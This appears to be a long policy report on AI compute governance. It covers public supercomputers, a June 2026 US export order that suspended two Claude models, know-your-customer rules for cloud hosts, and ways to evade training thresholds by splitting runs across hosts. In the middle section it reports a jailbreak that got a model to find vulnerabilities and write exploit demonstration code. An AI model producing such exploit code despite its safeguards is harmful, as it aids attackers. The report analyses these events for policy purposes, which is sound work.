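Requests for very large amounts of computing time take much longer. INCITE, a US programme that allots up to 60% of the time on some of the Department of Energy's largest machines, holds one competition a year. Researchers apply by early summer and start the following January. This wait is reasonable for a climate model that scientists have developed for decades, but an AI team's idea may be out of date before the team gets any computing time.

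### What researchers can do with public compute

The table compares public machines with OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The figures for Solstice and the gigafactories assume chips with the rated speed of a GB200 and would be higher with faster chips.

| Machine | H100-equivalents | Compared with OpenAI's fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,400 | 0.3% |
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 1.4% |
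| El Capitan | 44,000 | 2.5% |
| Solstice, planned | 230,000 | 13% |
| All seven gigafactories at minimum size, planned | 1.4 million | 79% |

The last row overstates the gigafactories' size relative to OpenAI's fleet, which will have grown several times larger by the time they open. But the comparison also slightly understates the public machines' relative capacity for research, because OpenAI uses about half of its compute to serve customers.

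Thomas Lippert, who directs the Jülich Supercomputing Centre, said at JUPITER's launch that "the most complex AI models can now be trained" there. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The whole of JUPITER, running at 40% of its rated speed, could do that in about 24 days. But its operators have to divide it among many projects, and the Wikipedia article *Jupiter (supercomputer)* counts more than 100 chosen through the first three calls. If 100 projects shared it equally, each would get about 3 × 10²⁴ operations a year, several times what it took to train BLOOM but far less than a frontier model needs.

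In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens of text, using a large allocation of up to 4,096 GH200 chips on the centre's Alps machine. Training took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. The team published the weights, the training code and details of the data, which frontier companies seldom do.

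Most academics have much less. Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 researchers for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) and found that most could use only a handful of GPUs and had no budget for cloud computing. They also estimated that, with careful engineering, four A100s could reproduce a billion-parameter model in 18 days. Its developers had used 64 GPUs for three days. Academics can therefore study how small models learn, adapt larger open models and look for flaws in them, but they can rarely afford to train a large model twice to test the effect of one change.

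Academic institutions' share of large-scale models fell accordingly, from about 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023, according to research by Besiroglu and others cited by Pilz and colleagues. Lack of compute was probably not the only cause, since companies also hired many leading researchers and had more data. Pilz and colleagues add that academics can rent chips from cloud companies, but that renting more than a few thousand can be too expensive even for a short time.

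### What the operators know and what they can stop

The operator of a public machine learns what a project is for before it starts. CoreWeave can see that a customer is using thousands of chips together, but Jülich also has a description of the model and the names of the people responsible. It can compare that description with how the project uses the machine, and later with the project's report. If a team that had promised to model proteins began training a large chatbot instead, the pattern of its jobs might reveal the change if staff checked.

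Publication also lets outsiders check the work. Open science programmes generally expect researchers to publish their results and name the machine they used. Companies usually have more freedom to keep their results secret. Public ownership does not guarantee that results are public, however, since El Capitan's weapons research is classified. Publishing a model's weights can also spread a dangerous ability, and the best time to consider that risk is when researchers apply for computing time.

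The operator can easily stop a project. Its staff can cancel a job in seconds or close an account, and the body that granted the time can withdraw whatever is unused. In May 2020, supercomputing centres in Germany, Britain and Switzerland shut out their users, some for days or weeks, after intruders broke into their systems. Those centres could act quickly partly because they had no rental income to lose. Garrido-Merchán lists graduated sanctions among the features of well-run commons, and schedulers at some centres automatically apply a mild one by giving lower priority to projects that have exceeded their quota. Allocations also expire, whereas a commercial tenant can often keep its chips for years.

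Public bodies will have a weaker position in the gigafactories. EuroHPC and the member states will be customers, so they can set rules for the computing time they buy, but the consortium will own the chips and decide whatever the contract leaves open. If a hyperscaler rents a third of a site and runs its own services there, EuroHPC may know no more about that work than an outsider would. EuroHPC could still ask for inspection and emergency powers over the whole site when it signs the contracts in 2027, but those powers will be much harder to get later.

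Governments can learn more about private machines without owning any. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments could require companies to report the performance of their largest AI supercomputers and how much infrastructure they have in total. These reports would help a government see how much compute its country has, but they would reveal less about individual projects than JUPITER's application forms do.

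### Is public compute worth the money?

The best argument for public compute is that it supports work companies have little reason to do. A company may not want to fund research that finds fault with its own products, and a researcher who depends on its cloud credits may hesitate to publish such findings. The NAIRR pilot made safe and trustworthy AI a priority in its first call, and Britain's AI Security Institute has priority access to Isambard-AI. One shared system can also serve many researchers. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American project with $9 million in public funding, runs large open models on a public machine so that academics can examine the models' internal workings without needing their own cluster.

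Independent safety research would probably benefit more from a modest public computer and good access to frontier models than from a huge computer alone. It does not need as much compute as OpenAI has, but it does need models worth studying, and no amount of public compute gives researchers the weights of Claude or GPT. METR was able to study Anthropic's models closely because it had an agreement with the company.

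The objection that public machines are too small is therefore much stronger against programmes that aim to compete at the frontier, as the EU says the gigafactories should. Critics also call public projects slow. EuroHPC chose Jülich as JUPITER's site in June 2022 and opened the machine more than three years later, while xAI had the first cluster at Colossus running in 122 days. Public projects can be faster than JUPITER, since Bristol finished Isambard-AI less than two years after the government announced it. But both projects had to follow public purchasing rules, and neither could have started its machine on gas turbines without permits.

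Public machines depend on the same suppliers as private ones. JUPITER and Isambard-AI run on Nvidia chips, and Heise notes that Europe lacks the expertise to build such machines without American help. Chips JU, an EU body that funds semiconductor research, warns that export controls, supply disruptions and dependence on particular vendors make Europe vulnerable. In *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*, the European Commission describes letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the gigafactories.

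America's AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration never enforced, would have capped Portugal and India at about 50,000 H100s each. A 75,000-chip site at Sines would alone have exceeded Portugal's cap, unless Portugal had obtained an exemption or the companies involved had won American approval. Private data centres in Portugal would have faced the same limit, so the rule is a reason to have more than one supplier but gives little reason to prefer public or private ownership of the chips.

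Some researchers want governments to go much further. Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models in a joint public-private project. It would begin with a pilot, grow gradually if that went well and eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects. Belfield argues that this could be safer, more secure and more legitimate than projects run by large technology companies or by one country, and that access to scarce chips would give governments and companies a reason to join.

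A single project would be easier to inspect and stop than half a dozen competing companies. It would also put nearly all frontier compute under one management, overseen by the same governments that had paid for it. It would cost far more than any current public programme. Belfield expects a frontier training site in 2030 to need 5 gigawatts of power, tens of millions of H100-equivalents and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. He accepts that the proposal would be much less attractive if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made such large facilities unnecessary.

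## The June 2026 order that took two Claude models offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its most powerful models. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone. The department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and withdrew the order on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. The order went to Anthropic rather than to the companies that own the chips, and it did not stop Anthropic from training new models.

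### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations use the model to find and fix software flaws.

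On 11 June Amazon told senior officials that its researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way to get Fable 5 to give answers that its safeguards should block. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), citing sources close to Amazon, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call about something else, and that White House officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon's contact with officials looks more deliberate in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

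Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government telephoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic kept them online past that deadline. It received the formal written order at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and users had lost access by about 10 p.m., less than five hours later.

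The Commerce Department sent a second letter on 26 June that let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the order in full on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July and promised to bring it back to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible.

### How using a model became an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has regularly sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually about specific customers. The letter to Anthropic instead covered every foreign national worldwide.

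Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited two legal grounds for the order: a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds.

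Using a model probably does not count as exporting it. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is treated as if it had sent the technology to that person's home country. But a user sees only the model's answers, not its weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not release it. Commerce could reply that a rival can train a copy of a model on many of its answers. However, the rule exempts object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it.

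Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government and calls the legal framework plausible on its face. He argues that export law applies most naturally to the model weights, and that some dangerous answers might also count as controlled technology. To justify a ban on all foreign use, though, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate.

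The order also conflicts with BIS's long-standing advice that use over a network is not an export. Companies renting chips to Chinese developers relied on that advice, and even in its November rule on those rentals, BIS did not claim power over remote access itself. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada challenged the June order in court, but Commerce withdrew it a week later, so judges may never decide whether it was lawful.

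The deemed-export rule is also why a ban on foreigners became a shutdown for everyone. If the order had covered only people abroad, Anthropic could have tried to block foreign internet addresses. But it also covered anyone in the United States who was neither a citizen nor a permanent resident, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations, so leaving the models on for apparently American users would have been risky. The second letter avoided this problem by exempting whole organisations, including their foreign employees.

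### What stopped and what continued

| Activity | Effect of the June order |
|---|---|
| Public use of Fable 5 | Stopped for everyone |
| Partners' use of Mythos 5 | Stopped, then resumed for approved organisations from 26 June |
| Use by Anthropic's staff | Barred for foreign nationals only |
| Other Claude models | Continued |
| Training | Not covered |
| Stored weights | Anthropic kept them, but needed a licence to send them abroad |
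| Chips | Not covered, and free for other work |

Anthropic trained a new safeguard while the order was in force, so at least some training continued. It also still had the weights, so it could restore service within a day. The order may have slowed research by shutting foreign employees out of the two models. Rozenshtein notes that these employees could include the people needed to fix the problem. The second letter let foreign employees use Mythos 5 again but did not mention Fable 5.

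The companies that owned the machines had a secondary role. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, said it was revoking access because Anthropic had asked it to, according to Reuters' *AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*. Because the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic, it needed only one letter to reach all the clouds that sold the two models.

### Did hosting give Amazon special access?

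Amazon hosted and competed with Anthropic, and had invested at least $13 billion in it. But Amazon's researchers probably did not need any of these ties to test Fable 5, because AWS had made the model available to all its customers on launch day (AWS, 2026).

Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic showed the report, writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers also tested Mythos, which ordinary customers could not use. Amazon had access to Mythos as one of Project Glasswing's twelve launch partners, all technology or financial companies whose systems were important to American infrastructure. Amazon did not have to host Claude to join, though running a large cloud probably helped it qualify.

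A host might also learn from what other customers type, though there is no public evidence that Amazon's researchers used other customers' data. Businesses use Claude and other models through Amazon's Bedrock service, which is meant to keep customers' data from Amazon's own staff. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* calls this design "zero operator access". Anthropic, Claude's developer, got a closer view when Fable 5 launched, because customers had to let it keep their prompts and answers for 30 days and have people review them, as InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports.

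Classmethod's *Claude Fable 5.1 Is Now Available on Amazon Bedrock* reported in September that customers of the newer model had to let Amazon keep their prompts and answers, and that Amazon's staff could review them. As the host, Amazon can therefore now see how other people use a frontier model, which no ordinary customer can.

Amazon's more important advantage in June was its access to the government. Jassy could raise the finding with the White House and the Treasury secretary on the same day. Amazon said governments often ask it for advice on security risks because it is a leading cloud provider. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said officials had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model, but it is unclear whether they had asked for the tests.

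There is no public evidence that Amazon wanted the models taken down. It had also reported the problem to Anthropic, and Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about every developer's frontier models. A shutdown might have helped Amazon's own models, but it removed a product from Amazon's cloud and hurt Anthropic, in which Amazon had a large stake.

### The dispute over the danger

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the jailbreak made Fable 5 usable as a cyber weapon. He said that officials asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that they reluctantly imposed the controls when Amodei refused. In his letter, Lutnick said the reason for the controls was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, as Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted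 to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports.

Officials already distrusted Anthropic's control over who used Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the company had added about 50 organisations to a government-approved list of 111. One was a South Korean telecom company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

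The government's general worry was reasonable. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards, and Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. If the safeguards failed badly, anyone could use those abilities. When officials first hear of a jailbreak, they may not know how serious it is.

The jailbreak seems to have been limited. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much less capable model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Moussouris also concluded that the report showed ordinary defensive work and did not justify the order.

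In an open letter with 126 signatures, security experts asked Commerce to lift the order, according to SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. They argued that programmers need such models to find flaws before attackers do, and that a Chinese model with public weights could do similar work. They also called Mythos-class models "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own description of Mythos 5. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, said the letter contradicted itself.

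Officials may have had evidence they did not publish. Semafor reported that they suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but could not establish why. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company. On the public evidence, the finding was too minor to justify cutting off every user.

Anthropic also argued that withdrawing every model with a narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases, since no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak. It objected to the process too, accepting that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with clear and fair procedures. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that it had not needed their review.

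### What Anthropic agreed to

Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments from the letter that withdrew the controls. Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's announcement said that its new safeguard blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless programming requests. It also said that government evaluators will get early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. The government will also receive a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research, presumably from the capacity Anthropic rents.

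The full terms are not public. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but it set no criteria and promised no hearing or appeal. Officials can therefore still influence Anthropic's releases with no order in force. Relations have since improved, and Lutnick said "We trust Anthropic" in September, according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

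Other developers also came under pressure. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. An executive order of 2 June had ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models, but developers now had reason to doubt that official requests were entirely voluntary.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

The government had already put pressure on Anthropic in a contract dispute. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which it had never done to an American company. The military could no longer use Claude, nor could defence contractors in their Pentagon work. The administration also told all federal agencies to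 stop using it.

The designation took customers away from Anthropic but left the models online for everyone else. It has lasted much longer than the 18 days of export controls. Sacks denied that the two actions were connected, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cited the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic.

Courts have disagreed about the designation. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that a federal court in California ruled in August that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

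The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk for the military. Yet Anthropic's control over its models also let it obey the June order within hours. A government that wants developers to be able to withdraw models quickly may be reluctant to depend on those models itself.

### Would the same order work elsewhere?

Owning most of the chips it uses would not protect Google from a similar order, because the licence requirement applies to the model. Its engineers could block Gemini on Google's own machines about as quickly as Anthropic blocked Claude. Ownership would matter more if the developer refused to comply. If Anthropic had defied the Commerce Department, the government could have tried to order Amazon, Google and Microsoft to stop running the models. Google hosts most of its own work, so if it refused, officials would have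 to rely on penalties and the courts.

A similar order would have little effect on a model whose weights are already public. Export rules exempt published software, and people can run their own copies without asking the developer. Commerce could perhaps make an American developer close its service or hold back the next version, but it could not recall the version already released. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model with public weights, was among those that reproduced the demonstration in Amazon's report. The government would have to act before publication, which makes early access for its evaluators more valuable for open models than for closed ones.

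A similar order would work differently on a cluster owned by another state. If OpenAI put a model's weights on machines at Stargate UAE, it would physically send them abroad, so the legal case for requiring a licence would be stronger than it was for Fable 5. Commerce could also order OpenAI to block access, but the Emirati owners would still have the machines, and OpenAI would need to keep control of its software and encryption to be sure nobody was still using the weights. A foreign developer on a foreign state's cluster might ignore such an order, leaving Washington to threaten its supply of future chips.

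European politicians saw the shutdown as a lesson about the risk of dependence. Nolan quotes the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe, who warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control. But public supercomputers such as JUPITER would not have kept Fable 5 running in France or Britain, because Anthropic does not give others its models' weights. To protect itself from such an order, a government needs both chips and a model it can run on them without the developer's permission.

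## Rules that would make cloud providers check and cut off customers

The June order went to Anthropic, and its cloud providers acted only when Anthropic asked them to. Some researchers want governments to involve cloud providers much earlier, by requiring them to check who rents large numbers of chips, keep records and suspend customers that break the rules. Providers could already do most of this, but American, European and Californian law required little of it in late 2026. Such rules would work poorly on developers that run their own chips.

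The idea comes from banking rules in the US, where banks must identify their customers, find out who ultimately owns a company and report suspicious payments. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed similar rules for compute providers. The rules would apply only above a threshold of compute, at first roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, so most cloud customers would never notice them. As a warning, Egan and Heim point out that US regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and that few banks complied until the Bank of Boston had to pay a $500,000 penalty.

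Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud providers secure models, keep records, verify what customers tell them and enforce rules.

### One customer, from sign-up to suspension

An American start-up that wanted to rent 40,000 H100s for 90 days to train a model would pay about $260 million at $3 per GPU-hour. It would have to negotiate with the cloud provider's sales staff, so the provider would have time to check the start-up before supplying any chips.

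Under Egan and Heim's proposal, the start-up might have to give its cloud provider its incorporation papers, its tax number and a list of its directors. It would also name everyone who controls the company or owns at least 25% of it, and say in general terms what the compute is for. The provider would check these answers against government registers and sanctions lists. It might have to report the start-up to the government if the source of the start-up's money was unclear, or if the start-up wanted far more compute than today's best models need.

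When a start-up rents compute, the cloud provider secures the building, hardware and network, while the start-up handles security for its own accounts and staff. Heim and colleagues judge that this division can stop opportunistic thieves but not a foreign state's hackers. They suggest stricter standards for providers whose clusters can train frontier models, like those that already apply to providers that host medical and defence data.

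Keeping records would take the least extra work, because hosts already count chip-hours for their bills. To convert chip-hours into operations, the host multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the fraction of that speed the software achieves, and the time:

40,000 × 10¹⁵ a second × 0.40 × 90 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.24 × 10²⁶ operations

The total passes 10²⁶, the reporting threshold the US government chose in 2023. The table shows when the start-up would reach each level. Egan and Heim suggested the warnings at 50% and 80%.

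| Day | Operations so far | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Identity checks and statement of purpose |
| 15 | 2 × 10²⁵ | Passes the training compute of GPT-4 |
| 36 | 5 × 10²⁵ | First warning, at 50% of the US threshold |
| 58 | 8 × 10²⁵ | Second warning, at 80% |
| 72 | 10²⁶ | Passes the US threshold |
| 90 | 1.24 × 10²⁶ | Lease ends |

The run would end below the threshold if the start-up's software achieved less than 32% of the chips' peak speed. Bills do not show this figure, so the host could use them to calculate only an upper limit, here 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations. It could estimate the total more accurately by reading counters in the chips or measuring power and network traffic. Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching 10²⁶ operations takes about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% of peak speed, but by the formula above, about 38,000 would be enough.

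A fixed threshold also goes out of date quickly. In 2024, hardly any model had been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but half of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 could perform that many in about three days. Egan and Heim therefore want the government to review the threshold regularly.

The start-up might tell the host that it is training eight small models, each well below the threshold. That is plausible if the chips work in eight separate groups, but probably false if all 40,000 exchange data in sync for weeks. Software could check for such patterns automatically, but it would make mistakes. If a host screened 1,000 large jobs, ten of them frontier training runs, a 5% error rate would produce about 50 false alarms, so the host would need to ask customers for an explanation before reporting them.

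The host would have to read the start-up's code to check which data it used or whether it had tested the model for dangerous abilities. "Confidential computing", which uses protected areas inside the chips, might one day let a customer prove one such fact while keeping everything else secret. Heim and colleagues note that nobody had fully validated these methods in commercial use.

If the start-up could not show that it had notified the government of its training run, the host could hold back some of the chips, slow the job or stop it. On bare machines, the host could not single out one model without seeing the start-up's code or data. Heim and colleagues would add an appeals process, which the start-up would want because a mistaken suspension would waste about $2.9 million in rent a day.

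### The two American proposals of 2024

The US Commerce Department proposed parts of such a scheme in January 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would require American cloud companies to verify the identities of foreign customers and their owners, keep the records for two years after an account closed or was last used, and drop foreign resellers that did not do the same. The companies would also have to report foreign customers that trained large AI models capable of helping with cyberattacks. The Commerce Secretary could ban or restrict accounts held by foreign persons linked to malicious cyber activity, or accounts from countries linked to it.

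Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, this rule covered every foreign account, however small, and no American ones. The start-up in the example would have given its name, address and payment details, but the host would have had to verify them only if the start-up had a foreign owner. The rule also left out American cloud companies' foreign subsidiaries. The department estimated that the rule would affect at least 25 companies, and as many as 1,837 if every telecom reseller in the country also sold cloud services.

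i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, warned that the rule would harm businesses, users and national security itself. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) supported the goal but called the methods ineffective. Feldgoise and Dohmen, in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, backed the identity checks but advised the department to delay the reports on AI training until allies had adopted matching rules. Their worry is reasonable, because a foreign developer that disliked the reports could rent from a host in another country. But waiting would also let the slowest ally set the timetable.

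The second proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024) in September, applied to AI developers and owners of chips. An American company would have to notify the department each quarter if it planned to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or to acquire a cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. It would then have 30 days to answer questions about its security, its safety tests and who held the model's weights. The department expected the rule to affect at most 15 companies.

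The start-up would have had to report its training run, but the host would not have had to report the cluster. At peak, 40,000 H100s perform 4 × 10¹⁹ 16-bit operations a second, or 8 × 10¹⁹ 8-bit ones, both below the limit. But this proposal would have covered a company such as Google that trains models on its own chips, and checks by hosts are weakest in that case.

Neither proposal seems to have become law. On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the reports on AI training. The identity checks rest mainly on an order that he signed in January 2021 and did not revoke, so the department could still complete that part.

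### What the law requires of hosts now

American hosts have some duties under export law. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that a host may need a licence if it knows a customer from China or another embargoed country will use the host's chips to train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The November 2026 rule on chips for large Chinese tenants gives hosts abroad a strong reason to find out who owns their customers. But neither measure sets up a general system of identity checks, and Congress has not passed the bills on remote access.

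The EU's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the companies that develop them, not on the cloud providers that host them. Other EU laws require cloud providers to protect their systems and act on notices of illegal content. Owners of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must also report the centres' energy use. None of these laws seems to require a cloud provider to tell regulators that a customer is training a frontier model.

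California came close to adopting a full scheme in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required operators of large clusters to identify any customer that rented enough compute to train a model the bill covered, ask about the customer's purpose, and be able to shut down the customer's work promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The AI safety law he signed a year later regulates developers and puts no such duties on hosts. China's monitoring system collects usage data from many hosts, but apparently not the names of models.

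### What happened when hosts cut customers off

Cloud companies have suspended customers without any law requiring it. On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian* and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing a huge collection of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft, whose terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, hired a law firm to investigate. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

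The investigators examined Microsoft's own accounts, contracts and internal messages. They found support for parts of the story, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. They did not look at the stored data, because Microsoft's privacy commitments forbade it. Smith acknowledged that the journalists' sources had information Microsoft could not get. A review that Microsoft published in May had found no evidence that the Israeli military used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

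Microsoft took 50 days from the first report to the announcement. In that time, the start-up in the example would have finished more than half its training run. The delay also gave the customer time to leave. The *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200 had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August story and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

Amazon acted much faster against Parler, a social network popular with Trump's supporters, after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. It gave Parler about a day's notice and took it offline on 10 January. Amazon could move quickly partly because the violent posts it objected to were public, and it had been sending examples to Parler for weeks. A judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service, and Parler was offline for about five weeks before it returned with another host.

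Sanctions give a cloud provider a legal reason to cut off a customer, but doing so can still lead to disputes. The EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, on 18 July 2025. Microsoft cut off Nayara's email and other services a few days later, although neither India nor the United States had imposed sanctions on the company. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services by the end of the month. In March 2024, after about three months to prepare, Microsoft had begun withdrawing cloud products from Russian companies because the EU had banned the supply of business management software to them.

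These hosts acted fastest when the evidence was public or a government had named the customer. With a training run, there is no public evidence and no government has named the customer, which is an argument for making the checks before the run starts. None of these customers was a frontier developer, and none is known to have provided a large share of its host's income, as CoreWeave's biggest customers do.

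### Splitting a training run among several hosts

The start-up could avoid the threshold by renting 20,000 H100s from each of two hosts. Each host would then supply about 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which it would not have to report. Newer training methods make this easier because separate copies of a model can combine their results up to 500 times less often, as *Distributed and Decentralised Training* explains.

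Two hosts could spot the arrangement if each noticed its cluster regularly exchanging data with the other's addresses. But they would have to compare records, and the start-up could disguise the pattern by varying the intervals between exchanges. It could also train the first half of the model with one host and the second half with the other. To catch this second method, Heim and colleagues want hosts to record how fast a customer uses compute as well as the total.

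They also argue that large-scale evasion would be very difficult. If the threshold is just above the compute used for the biggest existing models, and the next generation needs ten times as much, a developer would have to split its work among more than ten hosts. Few companies have large enough clusters. The argument is convincing for a developer far above the threshold, but one only slightly above it, like the start-up, would need just two hosts.

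Hosts would therefore have to share information about their customers, which competition law may restrict. American authorities have said that sharing information about cyber threats should not normally cause problems, and Egan and Heim hope for similar guidance on sharing customer information. A technique called private set intersection would let two hosts find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. It would miss a developer that used a different shell company for each lease, unless the hosts had traced the companies to the same owner. Careful ownership checks may thus do more to prevent splitting than better chip monitoring.

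Decentralised training on volunteers' computers would leave no main account to suspend, and start-ups working on it had raised about $145 million by mid-2025. But *Distributed and Decentralised Training* predicts that the largest owners of compute will stay ahead, since they can adopt the same methods and have far more chips. For now, a rich developer using several professional hosts is a more serious risk than a network of volunteers.

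### Developers that own their chips, and hosts abroad

By Epoch AI's median estimates, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI used slightly more than half of the five leading developers' compute at the end of 2025. These three ran mainly on their own companies' chips, so they largely had no independent cloud provider to check them.

Heim and colleagues say that a company should not escape the rules by calling its work internal. They suggest direct inspections, rewards or protection for whistleblowers, and possibly licences for hosts. Under these measures, the government would do most of the checking instead of using the host as an intermediary. Some rented compute may need the same measures. Amazon and Google, for example, own stakes in Anthropic, so they would lose money both as investors and as cloud providers if they reported a violation that stopped its work.

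Foreign hosts are another gap, because the US government usually cannot give them orders directly. Heim and colleagues discuss a "club" of countries that would sell advanced chips only to places with similar rules. This might work while Huawei makes too few chips to offer an alternative. But the club would also give other governments a reason to support a rival supplier, and American chipmakers could lose sales.

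### Privacy and private judges

Privacy is a strong objection to checking every foreign account, but a weaker one to rules that cover only the few companies renting tens of thousands of chips. Cloud providers already have these companies' billing data, and privacy law mostly protects people rather than companies. But foreign customers may not trust an American provider that reports to the American government. European courts have twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States for not protecting Europeans well enough.

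I think the risk to competitors' secrets is the more serious privacy problem. A record of when Anthropic starts a large training run would be very useful to Google DeepMind, and Google would be one of the companies keeping such records. The rules would have to stop a provider's cloud staff from sharing these records with AI developers at the same company, and regulators would have to check that providers complied.

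The suspensions also show why people object to private companies judging their customers. Microsoft and Amazon interpreted their own terms, and their customers could appeal only to a court, if at all. Many people would welcome one suspension and dislike the other. Musk's claim that SpaceX could take back chips from a harmful AI company raises the same objection.

Heim and colleagues would let hosts enforce their own safety rules as well as the government's. It would be safer for a regulator to make the decision and the host to carry it out. In an emergency, the host could suspend a customer for a few days while the regulator reviewed the case. This arrangement would not prevent political misuse, however. The June order came from a government department, and its legal basis was disputed too.

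### The 2026 proposals to slow frontier development

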